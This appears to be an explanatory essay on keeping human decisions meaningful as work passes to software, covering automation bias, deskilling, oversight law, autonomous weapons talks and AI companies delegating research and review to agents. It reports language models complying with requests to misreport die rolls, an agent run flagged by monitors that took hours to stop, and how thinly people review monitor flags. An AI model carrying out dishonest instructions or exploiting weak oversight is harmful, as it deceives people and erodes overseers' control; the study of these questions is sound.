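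The most serious effects seem to be rare in ordinary conversations. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports that researchers who analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude found signs of distorted beliefs in about one in 1,300 and of distorted actions in about one in 6,000. These rates are compatible with the 86% because the researchers were looking for influence strong enough to compromise a person's independent judgment. An analyst who accepts a sensible way of weighting her data wouldn't count.

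### Too many requests

A person who wants to check each decision may not have time. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed research on software that warns doctors about drug prescriptions and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the warnings. Many of these overrides were probably right, because much of the software warned about trivial risks. But a doctor who has correctly dismissed forty warnings can easily miss one that matters.

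Approving an AI agent's actions has the same structure. Suppose a programmer gets 200 requests a day and one in a thousand would do serious damage. Reading each request properly takes 30 seconds, or 100 minutes a day, and catches about one dangerous request a week. If she clicks "approve" without reading, she saves more than eight hours a week, and almost every request she approves is harmless. Whoever designed the process has asked for a kind of attention that few people can sustain, so it would be odd to call her lazy. It's also not surprising if experienced users of Claude Code stop approving each step.

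Managers have long faced a version of this problem with the span of control, the number of subordinates one person can supervise. Tomašev and colleagues argue that organisations need to work out how many AI agents an expert can oversee without getting too tired or making too many errors. The number should be lower for complex or sensitive tasks, but an organisation that cares more about cost than reliability will be tempted to set it higher.

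In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewers who can't keep up can either approve the work without really examining it or hand the review to more AI agents. AI companies already hand a great deal of review to agents. Pistillo and colleagues also expect review to get harder as the work gets more abstract. Somebody who checks code at least knows what it is for, but if agents also choose the research goals, a reviewer may lose track of which goals the agents are pursuing and why.

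Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole showed in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) that a boss who knows less than her subordinates tends to ratify what they propose, and that the busier she is, the more real authority they have. They didn't think this was always bad, because subordinates who expect to get their way put more effort into finding good proposals. That benefit doesn't obviously carry over to software, which doesn't need the motivation.

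### Losing the skill

A person can have plenty of time to check a machine and still be unable to, because she no longer does the work herself. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Software can help by highlighting suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such software at the end of 2021 but kept doing some colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared the colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

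| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without the software | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the software | 734 | 25.3% |

The drop from 28.4% to 22.4% is large, and the 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that routine use of the software made the doctors less focused and less motivated when they had to work without it.

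Critics pointed out that this was an observational study, so something else may have changed at the same time. Workload may be one cause, since the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The last row of the table also shows that doctors found fewer adenomas with the software than they had before it arrived, although software of this kind usually helps them find more. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors were getting worse at something the software didn't make up for. Tiredness could explain such a decline as well as lost skill could.

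Three months also seems a short time to lose an ability built up over thousands of procedures. If the effect is real, the doctors may have lost a habit of attention, which would probably come back faster than a skill. The study can't establish that AI makes doctors forget how to do their jobs, but it is a good reason to measure what happens elsewhere.

Pilots provide some evidence about which skills fade. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and removed the automation step by step. The pilots' manual skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the plane's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. This is discouraging for decisions, because people are supposed to contribute judgment when they take over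 from a machine.

### Blame without power

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she argues that a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it, while the nearest operator takes the blame.

One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot switched off. A pilot then pulled the nose up until the wings no longer produced enough lift, and the crew never regained control. The pilots made a terrible mistake, and much of the commentary blamed them for the crash. But automation had given them very little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, and it returned control to them at a very difficult moment.

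People seem inclined to assign blame this way even when they have no stake in the outcome. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) gave people descriptions of crashes in cars in which a human and a machine shared control. When both had made a mistake, people blamed the human more. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety operator and found no basis for charging Uber.

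The operator in Tempe had been looking at her phone, so she was not merely a scapegoat. But an operator can deserve some blame and still take blame that belongs to other people. If a company can expect its operators to take the blame, it has less reason to give them more time or clearer warnings. A decision can remain reserved for a person on paper for years, even when that person can't affect the result, because the organisation benefits from having someone to hold responsible.

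### What people ask machines to do

People can also lose a decision by wording an instruction so that they never have to make it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which participants privately rolled a die ten times, reported each result, and earned that number of cents. Reporting ten sixes would earn 60 cents, while honest reporting would earn 35 on average.

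In the first experiment, 597 people either reported for themselves or delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

| How people reported | What they had to do | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | State each result | 95% |
| Machine with rules | Specify what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Machine trained on examples | Choose one of three sets of past reports, honest or not | about 50% |
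| Machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues had expected the last two methods to increase cheating. A person who writes "if I roll a 1, report a 6" has to admit to herself that she is cheating, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can let the machine produce the lie without specifying it. But honesty also fell among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers hadn't expected. This suggests that merely having something else do the reporting makes lying a little easier, even when a person has to ask for the lie explicitly.

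In a second experiment with 801 people, those offered a machine could refuse it, and about half did. The rest behaved almost exactly like the people who had been required to delegate, which suggests that people did not cheat because the researchers had made them delegate.

In terms of the six steps of a decision, the person with the dial sets the goal and leaves the criteria to the machine. When someone is buying a television, this risks an unsuitable purchase. In the game, the participant and the machine both contribute to the lie, but neither considers whether to tell it.

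A human agent may refuse a dishonest instruction that a machine would carry out. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. They asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked humans, and by the writers' own account only about a quarter of the instructions requested any dishonesty. When asked to cheat as much as possible, the language models GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Many of the human agents refused and reported honestly, even though they lost money by doing so.

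The lies and the sums of money here are small, and all four models are old. Newer models may refuse more often, but the researchers couldn't rely on that, because the oldest model they tested was the easiest to correct. They tried three warnings in two different places, ranging from a general reminder about fairness to a flat ban on misreporting die rolls. The flat ban worked best when placed at the end of the user's instructions. It is also the hardest to use widely, because somebody has to foresee each kind of dishonesty and write a ban for it.

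An organisation that replaces its junior staff with software loses some people who might have said no. A manager may not have thought they had any part in her decisions, and may have found them annoying, but she could count on some of them to object if she asked for something shameful.

### Rules that require a person

Governments often respond to worries about machine decisions by requiring human oversight. Ben Green studied 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that they do more harm than good as they stand.

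He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies require. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and are poor at telling the two apart. He also argues that the requirement makes things worse by reassuring everybody. An agency can buy a faulty or unfair tool, defend it by saying that an official makes the final decision, and blame the official if the tool does harm. The policy thus gives a bad tool legitimacy without correcting it, and creates a moral crumple zone by law.

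Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it. If people can't do the oversight, the agency would have to find another safeguard or do without the algorithm.

The evidence strongly supports the first part of the argument where officials are correcting predictions. The argument is weaker where they are checking facts, as with the official who discovered that Catherine Taylor's record belonged to somebody else. The second part is harder to test because nobody knows what agencies would have done without the requirement. Some might have dropped a dubious tool, but others might have used it with no reviewer, and Robodebt shows how badly that can go. So Green has a better case against accepting human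 oversight as a *sufficient* safeguard than against having it. His demand for evidence is sound either way, since the burden of meeting it is small compared with the harm a bad tool can do to hundreds of thousands of people.

### Whether people and machines do better together

These policies rest on the hope that a person and a machine will each catch the other's mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but a little under a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

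Within that average, the combination tended to beat both people and AI alone when the people were better to begin with, but adding a person tended to make things worse when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to take advice about it. Combinations also did worse on tasks that involved making a decision than on tasks that involved creating things such as text and images.

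The meta-analysis is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI contributes, since most of its experiments predate chatbots. Results from later studies vary. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios to assess. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Some of the people using the models didn't tell them about important symptoms.

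The Swedish MASAI trial, led by the radiologist Kristina Lång, had a better result. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which software first scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest. In the software group, radiologists found 29% more cancers at screening and did 44% less reading. No more cancers surfaced between screenings in that group than in the other, which is good evidence that the radiologists hadn't missed more of the dangerous ones.

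The trial compared radiologists using software with radiologists working without it, not with software alone, so it doesn't refute Vaccaro and colleagues. But it does show that how people divide the work with software matters at least as much as whether a person is involved. The Swedish radiologists focused on the cases where the software gave them most reason to look, while Bean's participants had to work out for themselves what to ask.

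### Remedies

One popular proposal is to have people decide before they see the machine's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two similar methods, in which people had to wait for the advice or ask for it. The 199 participants chose which ingredients to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Taken together, the three methods reduced people's reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company that follows its customers' preferences will probably remove those designs.

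Deciding first may offer only modest protection, because analysts in the trial who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. But it also leaves a record. Only because their participants had answered before reading ACPAgent's reasons could Sim and colleagues see that it had changed nine answers. If officials write down their provisional decisions, their department can find out how often they change them and whether the changes are improvements.

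A second remedy is to ask people for fewer approvals and choose them better. The strongest evidence for this is the MASAI screening trial. The method it tested depends on an accurate risk score, because a cancer that the software rates as harmless gets less human attention than before. Anyone who copies the method needs some independent check on the low-risk cases, as with the hospital that has radiologists look at a random sample. For AI agents, it might be sensible to let them read files without asking but make them ask before deleting anything, though there is much less evidence for this than for the screening method.

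The obvious remedy for loss of skill is to practise without the tool. Casner's study of pilots supports this indirectly, since those who tended to let their minds wander while the automation flew had more trouble. In medicine, such practice could harm patients. If the software finds more tumours, a doctor who turns it off to keep up her skills may miss some it would have caught. She could practise instead on old scans whose outcome the hospital already knows. That would test her ability to see a tumour, but perhaps not her ability to stay alert through a long afternoon.

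Giving people authority to refuse a machine's result is the remedy with the weakest evidence. From 2014, Polish employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks were allowed to change the category but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Reports on the scheme attributed this to lack of time, fear of supervisors and trust in the software. Clerks may also have agreed with most of the results, so the low figure doesn't prove that they were afraid, but formal permission clearly wasn't enough to make refusal common.

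Aviation researchers use the term "authority gradient" for a gap in rank or experience so large that the junior person doesn't speak up. Tomašev and colleagues apply it to AI agents that tend not to challenge instructions. It also fits a clerk whose employer has told her that a program is more accurate than she is. The employer can at least check whether disagreeing with the program brings penalties that agreeing doesn't, such as extra forms or a worse performance review, and remove them.

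None of these measures shows whether a particular reviewer is still deciding. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing this by mixing deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones reviewers reject. Similarly, American airport security adds fake weapons to the X-ray images that screeners watch, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results inspectors already know. The scores may be too high, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. According to Pistillo and colleagues, no AI company has published such a test of the people who review what its automated monitors flag.

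Because a planted flaw has to be a mistake, it can show whether reviewers catch mistakes but not whether they adopt the machine's view on questions with several good answers. The trial with the analysts makes this limitation plain. To test whether reviewers adopt the machine's view, an organisation would have to vary the recommendation at random, roughly as Herdağdelen and colleagues did. Few managers will want to give half their staff randomly chosen advice, though they could run the test on past cases.

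### Being able to take a decision back

The decide-to-delegate rule gives people the power to take decisions back, but each kind of loss can make that power useless. Suppose the benefits department has used its fraud detector for ten years and has the right to switch it off at any time. Someone needs a reason to switch it off before that right is any use. If the department learns about its claimants only through the detector's reports, it won't find out when the detector wrongly flags honest people, so it needs complaints, audits or random checks that don't pass through the software.

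People then have to assess the claims themselves. By now the experienced investigators may have retired, and the new staff may never have assessed a claim without a score. The paper forms are gone, and the budget covers only the smaller staff that the software made possible. The department can still order the detector turned off, but claims will pile up until it turns the detector on again.

People can also lose a decision by acting too slowly. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. It took two and a half hours to stop the run. That would be quick for a benefits department, but it is slow when an agent can act many times a minute.

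A delegation can also continue after people's wishes have changed. Michael Schrage, whose work MIT IDE describes, warns that an agent perfectly aligned with what someone wanted in the past can lock them into remaining the person they were then. His argument is theoretical, but it supports the simple precaution of giving each delegation an end date, so that it continues only if someone decides to renew it. The department would then have to renew the detector every two years, and someone would have to check whether the threshold still reflects what people want.

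The surest way to find out whether people can take a decision back from a machine is to have them make it themselves for a while. The department could process a few hundred claims each year without the fraud detector. This would keep some staff in practice, show how long the work takes and provide results to compare with the detector's. It would also cost money and probably let some frauds through.

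People cannot stay in practice at every decision they hand to machines. It would be absurd to train them to time traffic lights by hand in case a city wants to abandon its software. It is reasonable to let the skill go for many small decisions, but people should recognise that they have then given up more than the rule allows, because a right to take back a decision is of very little use if nobody can still make it. Staying in practice makes more sense where a machine's mistakes would be grave, or where people expect to change their minds about what they want from it.

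## Decisions reserved to people in war, public law and AI companies

Because people lose decisions so easily, governments, diplomats and companies sometimes make rules that reserve particular decisions for people. A rule can require a person to take an action, such as picking a target. It can also let a machine propose the action but require a person to authorise it, or let the machine act and give people a chance to review the result. The rules used in war, public law and AI companies combine these approaches in different ways.

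### Whether people should choose whom to kill

The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. This definition covers very different weapons. Israel's Harpy NG can circle over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to destroy. Israel's Iron Dome shoots down incoming rockets, and few people object to it. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that even a landmine arguably qualifies. They think it is more useful to ask how much control people need over each weapon than to argue about which weapons are autonomous.

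The roboticist Ronald Arkin made an early case for letting machines decide when to fire. Soldiers sometimes break the laws of war because they are frightened, angry or frustrated. Machines don't have these emotions, and programmers can design them to fire less readily. Arkin warned of "daunting problems", such as getting a machine to tell targets apart, and didn't assume anyone would solve them. But if such machines worked, insisting on human soldiers would lead to more civilian deaths.

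Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that people have three roles in an attack, and that human control is meaningful only if it preserves all three.

A *fail-safe actor* stops the weapon when it goes wrong. Image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, mistakes a soldier would hardly ever make. So even if a weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers do on average, a person could still catch some of the weapon's mistakes, provided they had time to notice them. This resembles Lange's argument about the dermatologist.

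An *accountability attractor* is somebody a court could hold criminally responsible. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Suppose a commander sends a Harpy after radars in open country, the enemy drives a mobile radar up to a school, and the weapon hits the school. A pilot who saw the children and fired anyway might be a war criminal, but the commander neither intended to hit a school nor knew it would happen. Some people have proposed that states pay for all the damage their autonomous weapons do to civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that compensation can't replace punishment, because punishing someone is also a way of declaring that the act was wrong. They are right, although states could hold some commanders criminally responsible by making it a crime to release such a weapon recklessly.

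The philosopher Susanne Burri suggests that a conscientious commander would use autonomous weapons only where she knows that the conditions for permissible killing hold. She could meet that standard at sea or in a desert. But on a crowded battlefield, where the enemy may have autonomous weapons too, she can't be confident that the situation still resembles the one she planned for.

A *moral agency enactor* ensures that a moral agent makes the decisions about people's lives, bodies and property. This role depends on an argument from dignity closely related to Susienka's. Sparrow holds that when an autonomous weapon launches an attack, nobody decides whether the target should live or die, and that this is deeply disrespectful to the person it kills. Burri replies that a robot following its program is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey.

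Burri is probably right about the robot, but the complaint is about the people who sent it. If a general released lions into an enemy camp, the soldiers there could object to the general's conduct without blaming the lions. A harder objection is that a gunner who shells a wood doesn't consider the individuals in it either. Sparrow could say that the gunner at least decided to attack that wood at that moment, whereas nobody decided to attack whatever the Harpy finds in the eighth hour of its flight. The argument from dignity would then be strong against weapons that roam in search of targets, but weak against a missile that somebody fires at a particular line of tanks.

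### Five levels of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini don't think one level of control suits every weapon. They adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | What the program does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which to attack |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve it before the attack |
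| 4 | Selects a target and attacks | Supervises, and can abort the attack |
| 5 | Selects a target and attacks | Sets the goals beforehand, then nothing |

Under their proposal, every weapon would need level 1 or 2 unless states agreed on an exception. Each exception would specify what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Level 3 could be enough for targets people had chosen in advance, or in places without civilians. Level 4 could be enough for purely defensive systems that attack objects, such as Iron Dome. They would rule out level 5 unless the limits on time and place were so tight that a person had in effect chosen the target.

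At least one air force has been unwilling to use a weapon near level 5. Britain's Brimstone missile could search for targets by itself inside a "kill box" drawn by an operator. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan didn't permit this, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

The default rule would prevent a government from exempting its own weapons, but it would also let rivals veto exceptions. A country under rocket fire would be unwise to join a treaty that let its enemies decide whether it could run its missile defence at level 4, so the treaty would have to include the exceptions from the start. Automation bias can also weaken level 3 by turning human approval into a formality. To guard against this, Amoroso and Tamburrini would require training, as well as weapons designed to show why a target was proposed.

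### What the Red Cross, the United States and Russia want

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has the best-known proposal for binding rules. It would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon rather than all of them. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes the two kinds as unpredictable weapons, whose operators can't foresee the outcome of using force, and anti-personnel weapons, which deliberately target human beings. In a working paper for the final round of expert talks, the ICRC (2026) also recommended restricting the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and radars. This would exclude a house or bridge that becomes a military target because of how the enemy uses it.

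This proposal would reserve to people the decision to attack a person directly, but not every decision that kills, since a machine could still attack a tank with a crew inside. If the ban is meant to protect dignity, it is odd that it covers an infantryman but not a tank crew. The distinction makes more sense if the ban is meant to prevent mistakes, because a machine can recognise a tank more easily than it can tell a fighter from a farmer or notice that a soldier is trying to surrender. The ICRC's president gave both reasons in *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric* (2024), citing ethical risks and potential harm to people whom the law protects, but the second fits the proposal better. Amoroso and Tamburrini avoid the problem by treating vehicles with people in them as human targets.

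A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In the version that Amoroso and Tamburrini examined, systems could select targets under human supervision to defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks, provided they didn't select people. But senior officials could authorise exceptions, so the directive didn't always reserve the choice of human targets to people. Internationally, the US prefers non-binding guidelines, which would take five years to draft under its plan, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

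Russia also says that people must control these weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate called human control important for complying with the laws of war, but said each state should decide what forms that control takes. The delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and claimed that the weapons could reduce harm in war. The speech appears in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

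All three endorse some form of human control or judgment, but they disagree about who defines it and whether the definition is binding. Russia's position is the weakest, because a state that chooses its own form of control could choose level 5 and say that its planners had controlled the weapon. The American policy is more specific, but no other country can hold the United States to it.

There is some case for delaying a treaty on autonomous weapons. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians whatever weapon an army uses, and a treaty that the main producers refuse to join might restrain only countries that don't make these weapons. It is also unclear how much anyone uses them. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that, according to experts, nobody had confirmed the use of a fully autonomous weapon to target people directly. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*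 reports activists' claims that drones able to strike by themselves have already appeared in a few places. Both could be true, because wreckage rarely shows whether a person approved the strike. That difficulty would also make a treaty hard to enforce, but it isn't a reason to delay one, since armies will find these weapons harder to give up once they depend on them.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

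States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The treaty has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but none on autonomous weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

On 4 September 2026 a group of governmental experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument. The group's Dutch chair said they include a requirement for human judgment and control so that use of the weapons complies with international law. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had insisted on late changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Another United Nations transcript shows that Turkey stated for the record that these references to control set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control.

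Earlier drafts had left the main question open too. The group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that delegates had to consider whether people could exercise this control indirectly, before the system selects and attacks a target. If they can, even a weapon at level 5 might count as under human control. Much of the December draft restated existing law. It prohibited attacks on civilians, for example, and barred states from acquiring weapons they couldn't use lawfully, except in the minimum quantity needed for training and developing countermeasures.

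The treaty's Review Conference, which meets every five years, then had to decide what to do with the experts' text. Campaigners led by Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama also proposed negotiations. The conference stalled on its opening day, 16 November, because Russia demanded, without support from any other state, that observers speak only at the end of the session.

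The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts will work through 2027 and 2028 on an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. Anews reported that they are to recommend its legal form in 2028, so the conference left open whether the instrument will be binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the participants settled on "develop".

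The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The ICRC's view seems more accurate, because the states already had a text and have agreed to keep working on it, and the countries that opposed a binding treaty can still block one in 2028. But the outcome commits them to working on an instrument, which many had avoided for years.

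Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the Convention. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto, according to Anews. The states that banned anti-personnel landmines negotiated their treaty outside the Convention, and the United States, Russia and China did not join it. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably also begin without those three countries.

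### Nuclear launch

Nuclear powers have been more willing to name a specific decision that people should keep. America's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined America in a similar statement that year. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. Russia did not join the statement with Britain and France or the one with China.

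These commitments contain no exceptions, but none of them is a treaty, and a later government could abandon them. Governments also gave up fairly little by making them, because a president gains very little from handing a machine the power to launch. An army may gain a great deal from letting its drones choose targets when the enemy jams its radio links.

The American promise is unusual because it covers the information behind the decision as well as the decision itself. A president might have only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles, and if software produced the warning and ranked the responses, the president's authorisation would add little. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was a false alarm. He had no authority to launch anything, but his job was to check the warning before it reached the people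 who did. A promise that covered only launch decisions would leave out that step.

### When a score counts as a decision

In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing somebody a loan is a typical example. There are three exceptions:

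- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
- A law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The rule by default reserves the decision to people, but under these exceptions it reserves only a review, and only if the person asks for one. The difference is large in practice because people who don't know that software rejected them, or who have no time to argue, won't ask.

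The consent exception is weak protection for a loan applicant who needs the money, because she can't easily refuse, just as a job applicant can't easily refuse automated screening. The exception for laws matters more for public bodies, because it lets a parliament authorise the automated decisions its own departments want to make. Voters can at least object to that choice, because it is made in public.

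The word "solely" left a loophole, because a company could have software produce a score and a clerk sign the refusal. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scored people on how likely they were to repay, and a lender had turned down an applicant after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

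The test in the ruling is who has real authority, not who signs. The same reasoning would raise doubts about the Polish employment offices, where clerks hardly ever changed the software's category. But how "strongly" a lender draws on a score is a matter of degree. A lender that follows the score 99% of the time surely draws on it strongly, but one that follows it 60% of the time may not.

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

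This is a weaker standard than meaningful human control. A caseworker who reads the file and thinks about it is probably meaningfully involved, even if the software doesn't respond to the right reasons and nobody at the department understands it. So a decision could pass this test while failing both the tracking and tracing conditions. The Act also reserves fewer decisions to people than the GDPR does. It generally allows automated decisions with significant effects, provided people can get information, contest the result and obtain human intervention. It keeps a stricter rule for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

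### Designing for a person who can say no

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

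Most of Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't reserve any decision to people. Under Article 14 alone, an employer can let software reject job applicants as long as someone could have intervened. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate. Those authorities are the most likely to use the technology, so the waiver could remove much of the protection.

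Two reviewers are better than one only if they don't make the same mistakes. If each wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their errors are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. But if both look at the same blurred picture beside the words "94% match", their errors won't be independent, and they could both confirm close to one in ten.

The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, people these systems assess have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

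In September 2026 California adopted a law aimed at employers who let AI alone decide whom to fire. Losing a job does serious harm, and employers fire few enough people that a manager can consider each case. But any rule against decisions by AI alone raises the same question as SCHUFA, because an employer can add a manager to the process without giving her much to do. Herbert, the hiring manager, took part in the decision to reject April, but he did so on his software's advice.

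### What AI companies have handed over

When AI companies reserve decisions to people, they mostly do so voluntarily. Pistillo and colleagues describe "Handoff", in which the companies delegate their research and development to the AI agents they build. They divide Handoff into work, review and decision-making, and think it will be complete when agents develop their own successors without any human direction, execution, review or authorisation.

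AI companies have gone furthest in handing work to machines. Anthropic reports that, as of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged. On Anthropic's scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, more than 90% of its research work is at or above the level where AI does large chunks under close human direction. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, completing most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. That share was under 1% in February. Anthropic says that none of the work it measured is fully autonomous. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

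A total of this kind doesn't show how the tasks Claude leads are spread across projects. The figure would be about the same whether Claude led about a quarter of the tasks in every project, with people still involved in each project, or every task in a quarter of the projects, where people would do no more than supervise. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report which lines of research AI leads from end to end.

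Anthropic has also handed machines nearly all the review of agent activity on its most-used internal platform. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week there, and people read about 50 of these. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million, so people read roughly one in every one to two million. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's reporting that it escalates between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its agents' coding sessions for human review.

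The percentages can mislead, because a company doesn't need to read millions of uneventful transcripts if its monitors reliably find the bad ones. Software successfully directed radiologists' attention in the Swedish breast-screening trial, but a radiologist still read every mammogram, and the researchers could count the cancers that surfaced later. Anthropic hasn't extensively evaluated the final steps of its process, in which software summarises the flagged transcripts and people read a selection. Human review could also be too slow in an emergency. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, they would need almost two years to read them all.

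### Why the companies delegate

One of the companies' reasons for all this is speed. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so removing the waits could cut a session to as little as a fifth of its length. Some of that gain may not be real, since the waiting presumably includes time when nobody needs the agent, such as overnight. Still, people account for more of the delay as the rest of the work gets faster. If a project takes 100 days and agents learn to do 90 days' worth of it a hundred times faster, the project then takes 10.9 days, and people's work takes up 10 of them.

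Competition makes the delay caused by human review riskier. Anthropic has argued that an early lead could become a durable one once models help to build their successors. A company that insists on human review may lose to a less careful one that doesn't. This is a serious argument for delegating decisions to machines, but every company can make it about its rivals, so it supports a common rule better than it supports one company delegating on its own.

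AI agents can also produce more text than people can read. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to finish the text the agents generated. Nobody needs to read it if a computer can check the finished proof. People lose little by not reviewing each step when the result can be verified independently, but no such check exists for whether a new model is safe to release.

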